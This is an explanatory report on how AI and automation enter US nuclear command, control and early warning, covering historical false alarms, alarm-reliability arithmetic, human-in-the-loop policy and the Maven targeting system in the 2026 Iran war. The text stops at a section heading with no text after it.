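# AI in Nuclear Command, Control and Weapons Work: What Is Known and Which Nonproliferation Rules Apply

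## What is nuclear command and control, and what counts as AI in it?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. It includes satellites that watch for the heat of a rocket launch, radars that track warheads, command posts on the ground and in the air, and the crews who would fire the missiles. The US version consists of some 250 separate systems, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on NC3 (2026). Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace the US system to the radar chains and early computer networks of the 1950s and describe how it grew programme by programme, without a single design. Computers are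 used throughout. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that machine learning, the branch of AI in which software takes its behaviour from data, is a way to program a computer, so it could be used anywhere in the system that computers are.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues count nine NC3 systems, one for each. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises only five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states, a status it limits to states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International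 Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. In exchange, under what is called the NPT bargain, these members keep a right to civil nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. This report calls all nine "nuclear-armed states" because "nuclear-weapon state" is a legal status that only the five hold, though many writers use the terms interchangeably.

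### One attack, minute by minute

The US Department of Defense, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, lists five functions of nuclear command and control:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation (working out what is coming and where it is going);
- adaptive nuclear planning;
- decision-making conferencing;
- receiving and executing the president's orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces.

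*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) describes how these would unfold if Russia launched missiles at the United States. The timeline is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a prominent critic of US launch procedures.

One minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to several command centres. By minute four, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches North American airspace, and Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, share this job. US practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a single kind of fault cannot produce a convincing false alarm. But in Blair's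 account, ground radars first detect the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen, when the president is already weighing a response.

If the teams report medium or high confidence, staff bring the president and whichever advisers they can find into the conference between minutes four and nine. At about minute nine, the head of Strategic Command has roughly one minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences, and recommend an option. Nearly all the planning for those options happened long before. The military aide who follows the president carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The Congressional Research Service says the president could ask for a new plan if time permitted, but there would hardly be time in this scenario.

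The president then has until about minute 17 to decide. The president needs another half a minute to tell the Pentagon's war room which option to execute and to prove their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". Between minutes 18 and 20, the war room sends the order, a coded message half the length of a tweet. Crews check it against codes they already hold. The land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads land, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

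Managing and directing the forces happens before and after this sequence. It covers training, deployment and maintenance beforehand, and afterwards finding out which submarines, silos and bombers still exist.

Blair's timeline gives the president at most seven minutes of the half-hour to decide, and analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service put the figure at under ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to assess whether the alarm is false and to launch the missiles, which leaves two or three minutes at best. A missile from a submarine near the US coast might arrive around minute fifteen, before the president's decision time in Blair's timeline has ended.

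All of these figures describe the worst case, in which a president wants to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and bombers can take off early and turn back. A crisis that builds slowly could leave days or weeks for discussion. Still, the worst case shaped the system and explains much of the interest in AI. Hays (2026) argues in *On the Precipice* that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer sooner and so leave more time for the conference. Hays also reports that some experts fear automated aids at this stage would make a miscalculation more likely.

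### Always and never

A US nuclear weapon must detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million.

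The "always" and "never" requirements are in tension. Each extra lock, code or second signature makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it can also fail when a genuine order arrives. For example, missile crews cannot launch without a code from outside, and at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon.

Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, restate the rule as a requirement on computers: the system must always let authorised people detect and respond to a threat, and must never let unauthorised people launch. A warning program can fail by missing a real attack or by reporting one that is not there. A false report is harder to guard against, because a president who believes it and orders a launch has given a valid order. Every lock, code and two-person check would then work as intended, and the result would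 still be a nuclear war by mistake. The only protections left are the quality of the warning and the judgment of the people who read it. The United States had several false warnings of attack during the Cold War.

This is why nuclear operators distrust software that they cannot predict. Before a satellite or a radio link can join the core of NC3, it has to pass certification, which Hays describes as a formal process to ensure that a system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. The detailed rules are secret. Engineers can read conventional code and work out what it will do, but with a learned model they have to rely far more on testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, they need about three million independent trials with no failures. The one-in-a-million figure is a standard for weapons, not for warning software, but it gives a sense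 of the reliability that people in this field expect. The trials also have to resemble real conditions, and there is no data from a real nuclear missile attack on the United States.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also warns that combinations of advanced models can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he says this is especially dangerous where the standard for reliability is absolute. That standard is arguably an ambition, since human crews and older computers have made mistakes too. But the old system's failures are at least familiar, and an engineer who has to certify a particular model can't rely on that familiarity.

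### Three kinds of software

Rule-based automation follows rules that people wrote. For example, a missile-warning program might report a launch whenever a heat source passes a set brightness and climbs along a path a rocket could follow. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), existing early-warning systems work broadly this way, with software identifying a launch and its trajectory and human operators then validating the result. They add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

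In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples instead of writing the rule themselves. A training process then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. A model trained this way could learn to tell a missile's exhaust from space debris or from sunlight reflecting off something harmless, and Hays reports that work on such uses is under way.

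Lin explains that a person can in principle follow conventional code from input to output, whereas a learned model's "rules" are stored in a vast collection of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The difference is not randomness, since a machine-learning model can also return the same output every time for the same input once training has stopped. Lin adds that machine learning is at bottom statistics. It can find that a certain pattern of light usually accompanies a launch without representing what a launch is. If a reflection is unlike any in the training data, engineers cannot reliably tell from the parameters what the model will output.

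A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. In NC3, it could condense a night's intelligence reports into one page for the officers who brief a commander. Shanahan considers this kind of use a more immediate risk than it appears. In September 2025, he judged such models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. He also worries that a summary written outside the nuclear system can enter nuclear planning without a label showing that a machine produced it. This worry is more durable than his judgment about brittleness, since such judgments become outdated quickly as models improve.

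Public statements on the subject are hard to compare because people use the word "AI" loosely. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. In the same month, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Mishra and Reiner count rule-based software as AI, while Shanahan is concerned with modern learned models.

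### From a faulty part to a recommended strike

Even "machine learning in NC3" covers a wide range of uses, so a headline about AI in nuclear command could accurately describe very different systems. For example, one model might use maintenance records from one of the ground radars that confirm the attack in Blair's timeline to predict which component will fail next month. Another might combine the same radar's tracks with other intelligence to rank the retaliation options for the head of Strategic Command at minute nine.

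Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky, and the two models fall at opposite ends of nearly all of them. A wrong prediction about a component usually wastes a spare part, while a wrong recommendation could contribute to a nuclear war. Companies already do predictive maintenance, but there is no commercial experience with ranking nuclear strikes. A technician has days to check the maintenance model's output, and a commander has about a minute to check the ranked options. Technicians can examine the old component after removing it to see whether the prediction was right, but they have no similar way to check a judgment about an adversary's intentions. The radar would keep working if someone switched the maintenance model off, whereas a staff that had come to depend on ranked options might struggle without them. The last condition is a way to contain the damage when the model is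 wrong, which is not available once a missile has been launched.

Lin also notes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control. The boundary of NC3 is also unclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could do so. An AI model in one of those networks or sensors could influence what the president is told without counting as part of NC3.

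### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases from US policy on autonomous weapons generally describe how much control a person keeps over an automated system. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, according to wording quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on such weapons. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can act by itself, but an operator monitors it and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, according to the *Defense Primer* (2024).

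For the launch order at minute eighteen, a human is in the loop if the message cannot be sent until the president has chosen an option and proved their identity. An officer is on the loop if a computer would send the message at the end of a countdown unless the officer stopped it. Humans are out of the loop if the message would be sent with no one able to intervene. The US procedure keeps a human in the loop, and several governments have promised to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

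The phrases are less useful for earlier steps in the sequence, because a weapon's loop contains one decision about a target, while NC3 involves many judgments before anyone reaches that point. Lin imagines a chain that is fully automated from the first satellite signal to a confident recommendation to the president. A human is in the loop, since only the president can order a launch, but everything the president knows about the attack comes from the machine. Lin finds it unclear whether official commitments to a human in the loop cover the assessment of early-warning data. In Blair's timeline, the first such assessment comes at minute four, when the warning teams choose between none, medium and high. A machine could take over that choice without any change to who may order a launch.

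## How automated is early warning, and where has machine learning entered?

Software does most of the processing before US warning teams choose between no, medium and high confidence. It picks possible launches out of the sensor data, joins them into tracks and calculates where they are heading. As far as the public record shows, most of this software is rule-based. Machine learning has entered mainly in the related field of air defence, where NORAD has used it since at least 2021. In missile warning, the Space Force has tested a machine-learning filter for false tracks. There is no public evidence that a machine-learning model decides whether an attack is under way.

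### From hot exhaust to alert

Warning satellites look for the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile, whose engines burn for only the first few minutes of flight. An infrared sensor repeatedly measures the brightness of the Earth below and sends the data to a ground station. Software there subtracts the normal background, such as warm land and sunlit cloud, and keeps any point brighter than a set threshold. If bright points appear in successive images along a plausible path, the software joins them into a track. It then compares the track with stored profiles of known missiles, which differ in brightness, burn time and rate of climb. A match gives a probable missile type, launch site and heading. Once the engines stop, these satellites largely lose the missile, so they can only roughly estimate where it will land.

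Ground radars pick up the missile later, when it rises above their horizon. The delay of a radar echo gives the object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. Software discards echoes that match known satellites and joins the rest into tracks. A warhead that has separated from its rocket moves under gravity, so a short stretch of good tracking is enough to calculate where and when it will land.

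Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that if the processed data pass certain thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, the system automatically generates an alert and sends it to command centres, including the one in the Pentagon. People set these thresholds in advance. Officers at the command centres compare the alert with other sources before deciding whether to take it further.

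Requiring two kinds of sensor works because infrared sensors and radars produce false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. A harmless object in orbit can produce an echo but has no exhaust for an infrared sensor to detect.

Published accounts differ on how strict this requirement is. According to Saltini and colleagues, an alert goes out only after two independent systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president. Blair's timeline fits Hays's version better, because in it the president has already joined the conference before the radars confirm or cancel the warning.

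### From SAGE to today's satellites

The division of labour between software and crew dates from the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, an air-defence network that the US Air Force began in the early 1950s to stop Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to computers, which combined it into one picture of the sky. Operators selected a track on the screen with a light gun and decided whether the aircraft was hostile. The computer then calculated a course for fighters to intercept it.

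SAGE could not deal with missiles. In 1957, the year the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile, work began on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. Its radars in Alaska, Greenland and England covered the shortest routes over the Arctic. In October 1960, soon after the Greenland radar started operating, its computer signaled a missile attack. The radar was picking up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway. The designers had not allowed for echoes from so far away, and engineers later programmed the system to reject them.

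The first Defense Support Program satellite added infrared warning from space in 1970. The programme grew to 23 satellites, and the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Its successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), now provides the first sign of a launch. On the ground, the PAVE PAWS radars of the late 1970s and early 1980s covered the sea approaches, where submarines could fire at short range. The Air Force later added digital signal processing to these radars and those in the Arctic.

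Space Operations Command accepted new software for processing satellite data in September 2025, and Combat Forces Command accepted a new long-range radar in Alaska that December. Neither step is evidence of machine learning, because new software doesn't necessarily contain it. The Space Force also plans to spread its sensors over many more satellites in different orbits, because a few large ones make easy targets. But Hays points out that SBIRS has passed nuclear certification while many of the newer satellites have not, and that nobody has publicly explained how much weight a warning team should give to their data.

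### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The attack looked realistic because data written for a training exercise had got into the live warning computer. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert within minutes.

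In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern and differed between command posts, and the sensors had again detected nothing. NORAD left the equipment running so that engineers could trace the fault, which recurred three days later. They found a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in a device that sent messages to the command posts. To test the line, the device constantly sent messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

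In both cases, the errors arose in the computers and links that carried the combined sensor data to commanders, not in the sensors. Hays reports that the Department of Defense responded with guidance on using two independent sources, but two sources offer little protection if the data are corrupted after a computer has merged them. Officers caught both errors by checking the separate sensors.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 started with a satellite sensor. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles.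 He also distrusted the new system, and operators watching the satellite images saw no exhaust. Soviet radars could not confirm or rule out an attack for several more minutes, and when they could, they detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellite.

Much of this story comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, and he admitted that he had not been certain. He could not have launched anything himself, since his report was one input to more senior officers. But he asked whether an attack with five missiles made sense, a check the program could not make.

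### What one alarm is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows why an alarm from a good sensor can still deserve so much doubt. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The chance that an alarm means an attack is the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

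(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and false alarms on about 1,000 other days.

With a second sensor of the same quality, the system could count only the alarms on which both sensors agree. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days (0.001 × 0.001). But if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause that sets off both, such as an error in a model that processes both feeds, that cause alone would produce 100 joint false alarms in a million days.

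| Arrangement | Attacks caught, on average, in a million days | False alarms in a million days | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | about 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 0.98 | about 1 | about 50% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 0.98 | about 101 | about 1% |

A modest overlap between the errors therefore removes nearly all the benefit of the second sensor. Better sensors would only partly make up for it. If engineers cut each sensor's false alarms by 80 per cent but a tenth of the remainder were still shared, about 5 per cent of alarms would indicate a real attack. For a warning system that adopts machine learning, keeping the two feeds separate may matter more than making either more accurate.

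The result also depends heavily on the starting chance of attack, which nobody knows. If it rose to one in a thousand during a crisis, a single sensor's alarm would be right about half the time. Officers would then have good reason to take the same signal more seriously, which would also make a false alarm more dangerous. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that an AI model may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a real threat.

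### Machine learning in use: Pathfinder

Pathfinder is the clearest documented case of machine learning in regular use in North American warning. C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) describes how Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and other government sensors into one picture. Much of this data used to stay in separate systems, and staff in NORAD's regional sectors shared information by telephone. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said the sectors were already using Pathfinder.

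Pathfinder also uses radar returns that conventional software treats as clutter and hides to avoid confusing the operator, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. US forces in the Middle East have since used its algorithms to identify drones.

The best-known evidence for Pathfinder is a test on recorded data from 2015, when a man flew a gyrocopter, a tiny helicopter-like aircraft, into the centre of Washington without any single sensor system recognising it. NORAD later ran the data through Pathfinder, and VanHerck said that it detected the aircraft easily. This shows that the information was present in the data, but it is weaker evidence of how Pathfinder performs on an ordinary day, because the developers knew what had happened and a replay of one flight gives no false-alarm rate. The head of the Defense Innovation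 Unit, the Pentagon office that helped to build the prototype, said, without giving measurements, that Pathfinder had saved minutes of the roughly twelve that operators have to judge a suspected attack through North American airspace.

Pathfinder's documented successes involve a gyrocopter and drones, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the programme is also called "Air Threat Response". It has a limited connection to nuclear warning, because bombers and cruise missiles also arrive through the air and can carry nuclear weapons. Discussions of AI in nuclear command sometimes treat it as though it detected missile launches. Mishra and Reiner, for example, present it as an improvement to the early-warning systems that detect incoming nuclear weapons. Host reports in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* that the Air Force also planned for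 the programme to link systems on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace. That plan does not show that Pathfinder now processes data from the missile-warning satellites.

### A tested filter and a proposed fusion system

The Space Force's False Track Reduction project is much closer to nuclear warning. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that its staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That is about nine potential events an hour and about five real ones a month. The false alarms are candidate tracks that crews dismiss as routine, and very few could ever become an alarm like those of 1979 and 1980.

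The filter examines dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real events. At that rate, the monthly total would fall from 6,500 to about 1,300. The Space Force expected to start using the filter by early 2025, but it does not appear to have announced whether it did.

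It is also unclear whether the software would hide doubtful tracks from the crew or only label them. Sodders describes software that reduces how many false events operators see. A manager at Northrop Grumman, the company building it, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would flag a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. If the software hid tracks, the crew would not see a missile it had misclassified, whereas labeling them would let the crew catch the mistake but leave nearly as many tracks to check as before.

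Other uses are at an earlier stage. In 2021, NORAD ran an experiment that used machine learning to look for important trends in data from a worldwide network of sensors, according to Air University, the Air Force's education centre. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit issued a call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, for companies to propose software that would fuse satellite imagery, radar data and secret intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of missile and space threats. The software would have to produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The results would go to other machines as well as to human operators, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The call allows for workflows with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or no human step.

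The call covers missile defence and space threats in general and does not mention nuclear decisions. Still, combining radar and satellite data in one model could produce the shared errors described in the third row of the table. The call includes a request for a record of where each piece of data came from, which would help an officer trace an alert to separate sensors, as officers did in 1979. That check takes minutes, though, while the software would produce its conclusion in seconds.

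The evidence that AI has already entered the core of missile warning is indirect. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command. They base this partly on official statements of intent and partly on AI companies' partnerships with the nuclear weapons laboratories, which are separate from the warning system. They acknowledge that much of the system is secret and that they inferred some of the uses they describe. They may be right, but their evidence does not identify a machine-learning model used in missile warning.

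### Training without an attack

Engineers can train a machine-learning missile detector on real launches, because US satellites record foreign missile tests, space launches and missiles fired in wars. These recordings show what a single missile's exhaust looks like, but a nuclear attack could look very different. Hundreds of missiles might rise at once, some of them types that no satellite had recorded, while the attacker jammed sensors or released decoys. Good results on past launches are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform during such an attack.

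Even ordinary launches are rare compared with false tracks. If the Space Force's trial contained the usual 1,200 false tracks for each real event, only about 83 of its 100,000 tracks were real. A filter that missed one real event in 30 on average would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all 83. The team may have added real events to the trial, but Sodders gives no breakdown. The project also draws on operational logs, so if crews wrongly labelled a real launch as false, the model could learn to repeat their mistake.

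Simulated attacks can fill some of the gap, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. In 1960, a US early-warning radar mistook the rising Moon for a missile attack, a possibility nobody had anticipated. Simulated attacks can also cause false alarms if they get into a live system, as happened at NORAD in 1979.

Rule-based detectors have not faced a real attack either, so part of this problem predates machine learning. But rules are easier to fix. After the Moon incident, engineers could add one rule and work out what it would change. Retraining a model to correct one error can change its output on other inputs, so engineers have to test it again in full. Northrop Grumman's manager said that his company would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared. The company would first have to learn that each weapon exists, and it would have to repeat the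 tests after each update throughout the system's life.

### Where learned software could still help

Sorting clutter is the most promising use because it produces feedback every day. Crews handle thousands of tracks a month and usually find out quickly whether one was real, so engineers can measure how often the software is wrong. More sensitive sensors also pick up more harmless events, so the work will grow with or without automation. Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty equipment by looking for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings. This might have flagged the meaningless jumps in the numbers in June 1980, although a simple error check on the messages would also have caught them.

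The old rules for predicting a missile's path work less well when the missile can manoeuvre. Software can predict where a ballistic warhead will land because gravity determines nearly all of its path. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket and then glides and turns in the upper atmosphere, so its target stays uncertain until late in the flight. It also flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so it stays below a ground radar's horizon for longer. Satellites in low orbit can track its heat, but each sees it only briefly, so software has to recognise it as the same object when the next satellite takes over.

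Hays expects AI to help by dividing the tracking among radars, ships and satellites as conditions change, though he describes this as a future system. A learned model might also predict a vehicle's next turn from earlier flights, though there are far fewer of these than of ballistic missile flights. If a prediction were wrong, the next measurement would reveal the error within seconds, provided a sensor still had the vehicle in view.

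## Does AI help to choose nuclear targets or advise commanders?

Software has helped US planners choose nuclear targets and prepare strike options for decades, but there is no public evidence that a machine-learning model does either job. US Strategic Command wants AI to speed up planning and intelligence work, but has publicly described this mostly as a goal. The best evidence of how AI changes targeting comes from the 2026 US campaign against Iran, a conventional war in which an AI system proposed targets and ways to attack them. Parts of that experience are relevant to nuclear planning because it shares some data, networks and staff with conventional planning.

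### From a list of targets to a war plan

The president's guidance sets out what US nuclear forces should be able to achieve. Planners at Strategic Command turn it into a list of targets, such as missile silos, submarine bases and command posts, and assign weapons to each. Each weapon must reach its target at the right time and destroy it, and a warhead assigned to one target is no longer available for another. There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten weapons to ten targets, one each, and a real plan has many more of both. This work suits computers but doesn't require machine learning. A conventional program can score each pairing by fixed rules and search for the combination with the best total.

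Planners do most nuclear strike planning in peacetime. The military calls this deliberate planning, and the results include the prepared options in the president's briefcase. Adaptive planning means changing a plan or building a new one during a crisis, for example if an adversary moved its mobile missile launchers or the president wanted a smaller strike than any prepared option.

The main US software for both kinds of planning is the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network, or ISPAN. It consists of 17 applications from five contractors, according to Newell's *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software*. One of its two subsystems produces "fully executable nuclear plans and options", according to Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM Nuclear Planning Software Architecture to Be Upgraded*. The other lets several military commands plan together. In the U.S. Air Force's *Battle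 Management working to improve nuclear scenario planning*, the programme's manager said an upgrade was needed because Strategic Command must be able to act rapidly in many kinds of conflict. The Air Force has since merged ISPAN with a second nuclear planning system, according to HigherGov's budget summary, *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System*. The merged programme covers deliberate, adaptive and crisis planning, and consequence analysis, which estimates what a strike would do. None of the functions described in these sources requires machine learning.

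Besides the processing of warning data, Saltini and colleagues list three tasks around these plans that software already automates:

- tracking which nuclear forces are ready, without staff having to ask each unit;
- showing leaders their options and the likely consequences;
- composing the coded launch message once a person has made the decision.

The list does not separate rule-based software from machine learning. Saltini and colleagues also expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI, although they note that its manufacturer does not mention AI.

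A learned model added to ISPAN would also be hard to test. Newell reports that the 17 applications have to work together, and that fully testing this requires real data from classified systems. A four-person Air Force team eventually found a way to run new software on such data. A company offering an AI planning tool would need the same access, because a tool that did well on invented data might still fail when it exchanged real plans with the other applications.

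### What Strategic Command wants from AI

In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said he wanted AI to help him answer a new request from the president with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes these remarks, in which Cotton also asked for help processing intelligence and keeping track of his own forces. He said Strategic Command would never have a machine like the one that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

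Cotton's example is about adaptive planning, so it has little bearing on a decision made while missiles are on their way. A planning tool that saved two hours would matter more in a crisis lasting days, when leaders might ask for several new options and reject most of them. But people would also have more time then to do the work, or at least to check it.

In written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, Cotton said that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). He also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues report that he called AI "central" to modernising NC3. That word does not appear in the testimony's section on AI, where Cotton asked for "tailored incorporation" in a passage mainly about defending networks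 against intruders. He also said that the command needed more data scientists and described "opportunities" to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, so his account placed adoption largely in the future.

Other officers have suggested more specific uses for AI. At a 2025 conference covered by TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs US bombers and land-based missiles, proposed using AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a launch order. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cyber threats.

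Using AI to route messages is riskier than using it for maintenance, since a wrong choice could stop a genuine order from arriving. Neuman said that a human operator would not be able to work out the safest path with signals going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised. He also said that a human must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data. These statements are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot work out the safest path can't easily tell when the software has picked a bad one. The present system deals with broken links by sending orders in several ways, including through radio transmitters on land and relay aircraft. A routing mistake would do little harm if AI only added another path, but it would be more dangerous if commanders came to rely on AI routing and reduced the number of paths.

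Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke about AI at two conferences in August 2026. At the first, his command's annual symposium, he listed AI integration among the modernisation work already under way, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. At the second, for intelligence staff, he said AI could flag signs of change before a human analyst would, and could provide decision-support tools and wargames that quickly model missions for leaders. But he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technologies to use, as GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports, and blamed programmes that never mature and data that stays inside separate agencies. He was speaking of the military in general, so his remarks do not rule out a working tool in Strategic Command.

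In the same speech, Correll said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He also warned that adversaries could use it for targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). A Russian or Chinese commander could give the same warning about American AI. If each side speeds up because it expects the other to, neither may gain time to think.

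### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The Maven Smart System is a targeting program made by the US company Palantir. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used machine learning to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. By the time the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the system was combining radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). It then identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it replaced eight or nine separate systems.

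Since late 2024, Maven had also included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. Commanders could ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The published totals for strikes cover longer periods. US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures show the pace of the campaign but not how many of the targets came from Maven, or how many of them US officers would have found without it.

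### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school building had once been part of a military base, and US records still listed it as a naval facility.

An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that this tool had no link to the official database that US forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. US targeting rules include an optional check of the intelligence behind each target, but it is unclear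 whether anyone did this check for Minab.

Accounts conflict on whether AI played a part in the strike. Klare says this is unclear, but also cites a preliminary military assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The assessment and the officials' account could both be true if people left a false record in the database and software then proposed the school as a target. It is also possible that Maven had nothing to do with this target.

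In either case, a better model using the same database would probably have made the same mistake. Software that ranks thousands of records can also make an old entry look as reliable as a new one, unless it shows the officer the date of the evidence. But some targeting experts want AI to compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might well have identified the school.

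### How much of this applies to nuclear planning?

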